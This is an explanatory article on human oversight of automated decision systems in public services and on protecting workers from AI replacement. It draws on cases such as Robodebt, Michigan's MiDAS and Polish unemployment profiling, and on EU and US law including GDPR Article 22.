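# Human oversight of AI in public services, and the principle that AI should not simply replace workers

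## The two principles and where they come from

Public bodies increasingly use software to help decide who receives a benefit or which tax return an inspector should open. Some of these programs follow fixed rules, while others use artificial intelligence (AI), which infers its outputs from data. Human oversight is the principle that a person should monitor such a system and have the knowledge, time and authority to change or stop what it does. A second principle is that AI should serve the general welfare and should not simply replace the people who did the work before. Legislators have written both principles into law, occasionally into the same statute. Oversight mainly protects the person affected by a decision, while the labour principle mainly protects the worker who used to make it.

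### A score and an adviser

Between 2014 and 2019, employment offices in Poland used a program to sort people who registered as unemployed into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support the office offered, but an adviser could overrule the program. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the case. It is a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data.

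That encounter illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The category was a recommendation, meaning a score, flag or proposed outcome that a person should weigh before deciding. If the office had applied it without real human judgment on the individual case, the result would have been an automated decision, even if a person had signed the letter. An override is an adviser's decision to depart from the program's output. Meaningful human review requires a trained adviser who examines the file and has the authority to approve, alter or reject the category. Rubber-stamping is approving the output without forming an independent view. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it, and it can lead a conscientious adviser to rubber-stamp without being told to.

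The Polish advisers had the formal power to review the program's results, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. The program also displayed its results in a way that made it hard to judge whether they fitted the person being advised. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The EDPS concludes that the advisers could not, in practice, oversee the system. It uses the researcher Ben Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which people decide under a system's influence. Its practical rule is that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and build its safeguards accordingly.

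Here, the public domain means public bodies and systems whose outputs affect members of the public. It includes an employment office, but not a retailer's stock-control program. It also includes a program that an insurer uses to refuse payment for an operation, because the refusal affects the patient.

### From oversight to accountability

Accountability exists when an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, correct it if it is wrong, and bear consequences for it. A program can do none of this, so human oversight is supposed to provide someone who can. It does so through several steps, each of which can fail separately.

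Suppose the program puts a 54-year-old warehouse worker into the category with the least support. A named adviser must see that output before it takes effect. She must also understand the program's limits. For example, it may have his age and work history, but not the fact that a local firm has offered to retrain him. She needs the authority to change the category without a manager's approval, and she must record her reasons whether or not she changes it. Finally, the job seeker, her superior or a court must be able to question her about those reasons. Only this last step is accountability in the strict sense, but it depends on the earlier ones, because an adviser who never looked at the file could say only that the computer proposed the category.

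The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The overseer needs a technical means of intervening, access to the relevant information, and agency (real freedom to override the system). The overseer also needs "fitting intentions", meaning they have to want to reduce the risk to the people affected, and an employee whose targets reward speed may not. These conditions cover the first half of the chain well but omit the written reasons and the person who asks for them, so an office could satisfy all four and still leave the warehouse worker with nobody to turn to.

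The opposite failure, in which the adviser has no real power over the output but must answer for it because her name is on the letter, is worse. Khan (2026) applies the researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" to this situation in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, a survey of American legislation. Like the part of a car that deforms in a collision, the worker absorbs the responsibility for a failure of the system. A court or a newspaper can then blame an identifiable person, while the agency that bought the program and set the caseload avoids responsibility.

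### In the loop and on the loop

Laws and guidelines often describe the adviser's position with one of two phrases. A human in the loop must act before each decision takes effect. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, but decisions go out without her. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sharpen the distinction by asking what happens if the person does nothing. A person in the loop is a "gate", and no output can occur without her contribution. A person on the loop is a "switch", able to redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. They point to a well-known scale of automation on which one level has the computer act if the human approves, and the next gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux see a change of kind between these levels, not just one more increment on the scale. If the adviser is off sick, for example, claims wait for her under the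 first rule and go through unseen under the second.

Neither phrase guarantees that the person pays careful attention. An adviser who must sign off on every decision is in the loop whether they read each file or click "accept" four hundred times a day. Baum and Laux therefore distinguish this causal position from oversight, which also requires capacity, information and authority.

On-the-loop roles and their duties can also be sorted by whether they come before, during or after a decision. Before the program runs, officials can set its limits, for instance by barring it from assigning the lowest category to anyone with a disability, and they can revise those limits as results come in. During operation, a supervisor can stop an individual output before it takes effect. This includes decisions the office holds overnight for checking. Afterwards, an auditor can review last month's decisions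 and have the program corrected for next month's applicants. People already affected need an appeal, which is a separate duty that reopens the individual case. The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential because the operator can still prevent the harm. It also takes the most working hours per claim.

### What American legislators have written

Khan tracked bills on technology and work across the United States and found a surge in human-in-the-loop provisions from 2025 on. Most apply to a single sector, such as health care, education, criminal justice or the public sector. Their wording varies widely. Some bills prohibit "solely relying" on AI, while others make a human the "final" decision-maker or require "oversight", "significant oversight", "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" or "intervention". The bills often leave unclear whether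 a human must be involved by default or only on request, and whether that person makes the initial decision or only reviews it on appeal.

These differences can affect the outcome. The Polish arrangement would arguably have passed a "not solely" test, because an adviser took part in every case, and a "final decision-maker" test, because the adviser made the final click. It might have failed a "meaningful review" test, but only if the statute or a court had specified what "meaningful" requires.

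Khan sorts the provisions into four groups, roughly from weakest to strongest, starting with simple review. A 2025 Virginia law requires human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions, and a Kentucky law of the same year makes review depend on the level of risk or the type of use. Some bills in this group only require a company to report whether a person took part. Others exempt a business from telling people that it used AI if a person has reviewed, for example, a health care document, even briefly.

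Bills in the second group would give workers a right to "reject, modify, and override". The federal Right to Override Act, a 2025 bill, would give health workers that right over clinical software when their professional judgment favours overriding it. Two Californian bills from 2026 address reasons why workers might not use such a right. AB 2575 would shield health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, which bears directly on the crumple zone. SB 1011, on critical infrastructure, would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override. An earlier version also barred companies from using performance metrics that push staff to accept the model's recommendations. The current bill omits that clause, which would have dealt with a problem very like the one with the Polish managers.

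The third group requires reviewers to do work of their own. Under Washington's SB 5956, a 2026 bill, a school could not discipline a pupil based on an algorithmic prediction without an independent human investigation. This is much harder to satisfy with a click, because someone has to carry out the investigation. The last group reserves whole functions for people, which protects their work rather than regulating how they review the machine's output. A 2026 Illinois bill lists nursing tasks that AI may not perform, including assessments and triage, and Texas in 2025 prohibited the use of algorithms to deny health care benefits.

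### Four versions of the labour principle

The two principles are connected in practice because careful review takes staff time. If an office handles 300 claims a week and a proper review takes twenty minutes, review alone takes 100 hours a week, or about two and a half full-time posts. Agencies usually buy automation to save those hours. An agency that requires careful review therefore needs staff to do it, and if it cuts those staff, reviews will have to be quicker.

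"AI should not simply replace workers" can mean at least four things, and three terms help to separate them. Displacement is the loss of a job, hours or pay because a system now does the work. Transfer of duties means moving a task from employees to a system, whether or not anyone loses a job. Augmentation means using AI to make workers more capable or to give them new tasks, without removing their existing ones.

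Under the narrowest version of the principle that AI should not simply replace workers, AI may not make the decision itself. For example, Washington State's SB 5395, passed in 2026, requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health benefit. The second version forbids using AI in ways that cost anyone a job. The third forbids transferring workers' duties to AI, as the Illinois nursing bill does for the tasks it names. New York State's LOADinG Act, a law on automated decision-making in state agencies, covers both job losses and the transfer of duties. The fourth and broadest version requires only that AI benefit society overall, so it allows job losses if the gains are large and widely shared.

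If an employment office has a program do the sorting its advisers used to do, and moves the advisers to home visits at the same pay, it satisfies the second version because nobody has lost a job, but violates the third because the program has taken over the advisers' task. If the office instead dismisses all but one adviser and keeps her to sign the program's decisions, it satisfies the first version, at least on paper, because a human still decides. A human-in-the-loop clause therefore protects only the job of the person who signs, and protecting more jobs takes a requirement about the time or substance of review.

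Augmentation is an awkward fit among the four because employers can so easily claim it. Khan cites Sarah Fox and Samantha Shorey's term "augmentation-washing", which means using the word to hide worse working conditions. An adviser who keeps her job but loses her discretion may in time lose her skill and then her pay grade. Neither a ban on automated decisions nor a ban on dismissals would cover these losses.

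### The international texts

Both principles predate most of these statutes. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines describe human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight and add a third model, human-in-command, in which people control the system as a whole and decide whether and when to use it. They also say AI should support people in their jobs and "aim for the creation of meaningful work". The group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) turned the guidelines into a self-assessment checklist for organisations, with a heading on "Impact on Work and Skills". Both documents were voluntary, but the EU's AI Act has since made the oversight principle binding for high-risk systems. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the legal newsletter In Principle, explains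 that the Act's recitals refer back to the guidelines and that Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them.

A month after the guidelines, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The current version, from 2024, calls for safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight" and for ways for people to override, repair or shut down a system that risks undue harm. It also calls for traceability of data, processes and decisions, so that someone can later analyse an output and answer questions about it. This is the record-keeping step of the accountability chain. Governments are also asked to ensure "a fair transition for workers", with training and social protection for those whom AI displaces. The OECD therefore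 accepts that displacement will happen and asks governments to soften its effects. This approach, together with the aim that the benefits be "broadly and fairly shared", is the fourth version of the labour principle. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but they carry a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best to follow them.

UNESCO's 193 member states then adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). Its announcement, reprinted in India Education Diary as *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, frames human oversight in terms of responsibility, which "must always lie with humans". UNESCO also asks governments to assess AI's effects on employment and to work with companies and unions towards a fair transition for employees at risk. This is also voluntary, and is closer to the OECD's approach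 of softening the effects on workers than to a ban on replacing them.

Only the fourth text is a treaty. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Article 8 requires each party to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risk, and Article 9 requires accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These duties will bind the parties once the convention is in force, which requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026 (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so none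 of the three required member-state ratifications has yet been made. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so the treaty adds little to the law those companies already face.

None of the convention's principles deals with jobs, so only the oversight principle appears in a treaty so far. Internationally, the labour principle rests on recommendations. The OECD's *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market* (2026) found that governments handle AI at work primarily through existing labour-market policy, with few measures written for AI alone.

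## Robodebt and MiDAS: two benefit systems that removed the caseworker

The international texts on oversight all date from 2019 or later. By then, Australia and the US state of Michigan had each spent years using software to accuse benefit claimants of taking too much money, often before a caseworker had looked at the file. Australia's scheme is known as Robodebt, and Michigan's program was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Both used rule-based software, not modern AI.

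Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, agrees that Robodebt was not technically AI. He sums up the message of the 2023 Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme as "There should have been a human in the loop." That is only partly right, because people remained in parts of both Robodebt and MiDAS and still made false findings.

### How averaging creates a debt

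People on income support in Australia report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight falls if they earn more than a threshold. Employers only have to give the tax office an annual figure. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services divided that figure evenly across the fortnights it covered and compared each share with what the claimant had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the program credits her with A$1,000 in every fortnight in which she earned nothing. Under a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, earnings of A$1,000 would cut her payment by A$450. The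 program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. A 10% penalty of the kind the scheme used would raise the false debt to A$6,435. Her annual income and her fortnightly reports are both accurate, so the error comes entirely from the averaging.

This debt would not have arisen if the employer had told the tax office that the job ended in December, because the program would then have spread the money over only the months worked. But employers did not have to give dates. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter from a Senate committee's inquiry into the scheme, cites tax office figures showing that 49.1% of the income records the office sent in 2016 showed a full year of employment, but such a record did not prove that the person had worked all year. Correct dates would not have helped a casual worker with irregular shifts.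 Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the Royal Commission, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging also suits students badly, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

### What caseworkers used to check

The department had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. According to the Royal Commission's overview chapter, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers chose about 20,000 cases a year in which an overpayment looked most likely, read what the department already held and contacted the claimant. If that did not settle the matter, they required the employer to supply detailed pay records. They sometimes averaged a claimant's income, but only in limited circumstances, and often after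 the claimant had agreed that the average matched her real earnings.

In about 25.5% of mismatches in 2009–10, these checks produced evidence from the claimant or the employer that the payment had been correct, according to the Parliament of Australia inquiry.

In November 2014 a departmental official wrote that tax data for 2013–14 had produced matches for 260,000 customers, but staff could review only about 30,000 that year. Her email, which appears in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), proposed calculating debts automatically "without verification from employers". Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for payment integrity, replied that the savings over four years would probably approach A$1 billion.

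The measure the government adopted in May 2015 covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Officers reviewing 30,000 a year would have needed almost 29 years to finish. The government expected the whole package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. The Royal Commission found that keeping staff out of the process was critical to the savings.

Officials already had signs that averaging inflated debts. A November 2014 test on 2010–11 records produced an overpayment in 94% of cases, and a paper the following month recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. The 94% is hard to reconcile with manual review, which had cleared a quarter of the mismatches even though officers picked the most suspicious files.

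### The burden of proof

Under Robodebt, the department sent the claimant a letter with the employer's figure and directed her to a website to confirm or correct it. The program averaged the figure if she did not reply, and often did so even if she confirmed it, which nobody had warned her about. The woman in the example could incur a debt by truthfully confirming that she had earned A$26,000 that year.

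To avoid this she needed payslips or bank statements that showed when she had earned the money, sometimes up to five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and claimants, unlike the department, had no legal power to demand records from the rest. Departmental staff left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

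Many letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averages. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. It was opening 10,000 to 20,000 cases a week, compared with 20,000 a year under the old routine.

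The department recovered the money by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds and sending debt collectors. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse interviewed in Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), lost A$11,500 from her bank account overnight in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting a young man's suicide.

In the labour principle's terms, Robodebt transferred caseworkers' duties, but only some of them went to a machine. The program did the arithmetic, while claimants, unpaid and untrained, had to find the evidence. The Community and Public Sector Union, which represents the department's staff, told the Senate inquiry that successive budget cuts had left too few people to do the job properly. It called the result "a classic false economy" because staff had to leave other work to handle disputes over wrong debts.

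Later events support the union. The online system failed so badly that the department brought in many workers on short-term contracts and through labour-hire firms. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reports that the government had expected the scheme to save A$4.7 billion, but in the end it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

### Who answered for it

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which made benefits policy, advised that averaging might conflict with the Social Security Act because the Act tied payments to actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 ministers received a minute acknowledging that the plan would need legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later left out averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz concluded in a draft advice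 that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised the draft or acted on it.

The scheme ended only after two claimants went to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that an average could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone, and the court declared in one of the two cases, *Amato*, that an average was not enough to prove a debt.

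Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her July 2023 report. She found that public servants had gone to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings, and that there had been dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. A sealed chapter of her report referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

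In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services as they prepared the 2015 Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary in that department, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions made to its investigators could not be used as evidence in a criminal court. In terms of the accountability chain, Australians eventually got an explanation and a correction, but no official faced a criminal trial.

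Compensation came in stages. In 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in debts. A class action added about A$112 million, which claimants received in 2022. The Royal Commission then uncovered information that the judge who approved that settlement had not considered, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost of the scheme to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Services Australia, the department's successor, says in *New robodebt class action settlement* that payments to people who asked for an individual assessment will not start until mid-2028.

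### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, a more serious charge than owing money. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency let the program find fraud and set penalties with no employee involved. Government Technology reports that the agency also ran the program on old claims, some from 2007. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a mismatch between two sets of figures cannot show.

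Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She averaged her pay herself, reporting half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name and learned the details of the accusation only at the end. Her experience fits a 2016 state audit that told the agency to explain its accusations better, covered in FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

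The state then reviewed its own findings, starting with 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone. It found 93% of them wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the complete results for 62,784 cases in which the accused person had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the fraud findings in the 40,195 cases the computer had resolved, and 44% in the 22,589 cases it had flagged and passed to an investigator.

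The fraud findings were wrong about half as often when an investigator took part. It is hard to say how much of that improvement came from the investigators, because nobody assigned the cases at random, and the ones that reached a person may have differed from the start. The agency maintained that in most reversals the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Even so, 44% of the 22,589 cases that went to an investigator were reversed, which means almost 10,000 people or households were wrongly labelled as frauds, or somewhat fewer if some had several cases.

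By May 2017 reviewers had reversed 6,872 of the fraud findings that had involved staff, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of these cases, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the claimant had worked in weeks when they claimed to be out of work. Robodebt made the same error over a longer period. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Only 15% of the reversals came from new information that the agency obtained by contacting the claimant. A bad method used across thousands of files therefore explains much more of the error than carelessness about individual files.

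The state moved the agency's director to special projects in January 2017 and began refunding US$20.8 million. Jennifer Lord, the lawyer who filed a damages suit in 2015, worried in InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* that some of the accused would never have a remedy. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in that suit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to a US$20 million settlement later that year.

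### Would a reviewer have been enough?

If Australia had kept an officer to approve each debt, she could still have approved the one in the example. The woman's file would show a tax office figure of A$26,000, 26 fortnights and no reply to the letter. The officer would check the division, find it correct and approve the debt, because her instructions allow her to rely on an average when a claimant has not answered. She would not be rubber-stamping the debt, and she need not suffer from automation bias. Experiments on human reviewers mostly test whether people notice a program's mistakes, but here the program would have followed its unlawful rule perfectly.

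Australia came close to testing this in 2015, before the online system opened, when the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases. They also relied on the tax office's figure to raise a debt when the claimant did not respond. Michigan's investigators were in a similar position when they worked with quarterly averages.

Appeals corrected individual debts but did not stop the department from using a legally flawed method. Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where claimants could challenge a decision, set debts aside because an average alone did not prove that anyone had earned the money. The department recalculated those debts and kept averaging income for everyone else. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Many people with the same kind of debt never appealed, and their debt notices did not explain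 how the department had calculated the amount.

Review of the whole system can also fail. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 and found that about 20% of cases ended without a debt, a rate similar to that under manual investigation. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information available, but that information did not include the fortnightly pay records that officers had once collected. He relied on what the departments told him about the scheme's legality, and Wilson had misled him. An overseer of the rule needs independent legal advice and a way to obtain documents that the agency would prefer to withhold.

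There is still a good argument for keeping the caseworker, who under the old routine had to obtain evidence of actual earnings if the claimant could not supply it. In the example, she would have asked the employer for pay records, seen that the wages stopped in December and closed the file. This duty would have prevented a large share of the false debts in both places, because fortnightly or weekly records would have replaced the average. It is closer to the independent investigation in Washington's school discipline bill than to a power to approve or reject. It also requires the staff hours that the Australian measure was meant to save.

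Experienced staff can also notice a pattern before any court does. One compliance worker told the union that their team had no chance to examine the online system before it started and "could have pointed out many problems". Such knowledge protects claimants only if someone who can change the rule has to listen.

### What the two governments changed

Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and required trained staff to make them. That change alone might have left the quarterly averages in use, but the settlement of a federal lawsuit also set requirements for evidence. Under the agreement, described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency must obtain wage records that it can attribute to particular weeks, make all reasonable attempts to reach the claimant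 and delay collection while an appeal is pending. Having staff make the decisions did not guarantee accuracy. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of cases, although appeals often bring out new facts and some of those decisions probably predated the change.

The Australian reform that most directly addresses the original failure concerns budget papers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new spending proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that officials attach any legal advice on that question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process. If officials had followed such a rule in 2015, Cabinet would have seen the warning from the Department of Social Services' lawyers.

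Other safeguards are sensible checks on a bill, but they would have missed Robodebt because its designers never asked for one. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who request new legislation, requires them to get legal advice before proposing to automate decisions that involve discretion or judgement. It also warns them that Senate committees will look for systems that apply fixed criteria where each case should be decided on its merits.

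More broadly, the Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. People would have a clear route to review, and agencies would state in plain language that they use automation and publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. The Commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules would have mattered most for Robodebt, because any social security lawyer who read the averaging rule could have objected before the first letter went out.

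The government agreed to consider the framework and held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, it gave the Attorney-General the job of developing one (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September and complained that the framework still did not exist more than two years after the Royal Commission (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). *No more Robodebt* (The Medical Republic, 2026) reports that her bill would create both the framework and the audit body.

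A narrower duty is already law and takes effect on 10 December 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains that organisations under the Privacy Act will then have to include key details of their automated decisions in their privacy policies. Terry Carney is a former tribunal member whose legal criticism of averaging helped one of his successors to rule against it in 2018. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he accepts that reforms of this general kind give individuals better protection, but argues that they do little about the more powerful structural causes of schemes like Robodebt.

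## The European Union: a right to human intervention and a duty of human oversight

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives each person a right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on the companies that build high-risk AI systems and on the organisations that use them, whether or not anyone complains. Robodebt and MiDAS would probably have come under Article 22 only, because it covers any automated processing of personal data, however simple, while the AI Act excludes programs that just carry out rules people have written.

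A hypothetical case shows how the two laws work. A city's housing-benefit office buys a program, trained on past claims, that estimates whether an applicant qualifies and recommends approval or refusal. A caseworker signs each decision. The program recommends refusing a self-employed courier's claim because his bank statements show €400 a month more than he declared. The extra money is his sister's repayment of a loan, not income, but the caseworker has thirty files to clear before lunch and signs the refusal.

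### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing housing benefit plainly has legal effects, so the courier's case depends on whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. The GDPR does not specify how much a person must do for a decision to fall outside Article 22. If a signature were enough, any office could avoid the article by having someone sign each automated decision.

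Regulators reject that reading. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, has consistently said that human involvement must be meaningful and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

A Dutch court looked for the same things when four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after Uber's systems flagged them for suspected fraud. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that the court ruled for three of the four because Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. The company had to produce this evidence, which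 helps people like the courier, who cannot see whether the caseworker opened his bank statements or only looked at the recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human actually made a decision.

Article 22 still allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and safeguards the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. Housing benefit is not based on a contract, and someone who needs the money for rent can hardly consent freely. The office would therefore need a law that authorises automated refusals.

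Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has treated the same three rights as the minimum where a law authorises the decision. All three rights apply after the program has decided. Under such a law, the office could refuse the courier without anyone reading his file, as long as a person looked at it once he objected. Claimants who did not object would get no review, and in Australia many people with averaged debts never appealed.

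### SCHUFA and the score that decides

In December 2023 the Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by placing a person at the end of the process. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

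The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include the result of a calculation. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case, so the score already had a significant effect on the applicant. A narrower reading would also have left a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could have said it made no decision and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

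According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 22 applies when the automated output was decisive for the final decision, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. If caseworkers sign nearly every refusal the program proposes, the office has a legal problem, even though each of them is free to disagree. Agreement alone proves little, since the program may usually be right, so a court would also want to know whether anyone checked the facts independently.

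It is less certain how far the ruling applies within a single office. SCHUFA calculated the scores and banks used them, and the Court's argument about a gap in protection depends on that division. The housing office both runs the program and makes the decision, so the courier at least knows whom to hold responsible. But the argument about heavy reliance also applies to the housing office, and it matches the EDPS's advice to presume automation where staff rely heavily on recommendations.

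### An explanation the claimant can use

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reason for it. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested she might not pay.

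The Court held that the person must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the company believes that an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

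For the courier, a suitable explanation might be that the program would have recommended approval if his bank statements had shown €400 a month less. He would know at once which payments were responsible and could send a letter from his sister. A list of the program's 200 variables would not help him.

If the caseworker reviews the file well enough to take the decision outside Article 22, the courier may lose this right to an explanation, even though the program's recommendation influenced the caseworker. Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap. When an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person is entitled to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final decision. This applies to most kinds of high-risk system, including those used for benefits.

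### The unfinished reform of Article 22

The EU's digital reform package, known as the "Digital Omnibus", has not changed Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission proposed the package in November 2025 as two sets of amendments. The set amending the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the set that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal as of early December 2026.

The Commission proposed two changes to Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the first, the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The second would make the contract exception easier to use. At present, a company may struggle to show that automation was necessary if a person could have made the decision instead. Under the proposal, that possibility would not by itself prevent the company from showing necessity.

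Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, writing for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases. According to Turki, they concluded that Uber would have had a stronger case against the deactivated drivers, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contract with them. The exercise is hypothetical, and a court might still have found that Uber treated the drivers unfairly.

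The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, moved away from the Commission's version. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council text that appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. The next version, described in the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), kept the prohibition with limited exceptions. It moved the Commission's point about contracts to a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides the interpretation of an EU law.

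The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to adopt its position in February, after which the two institutions will negotiate a final text with the Commission. The United Kingdom has already replaced the version of Article 22 that it kept after Brexit.

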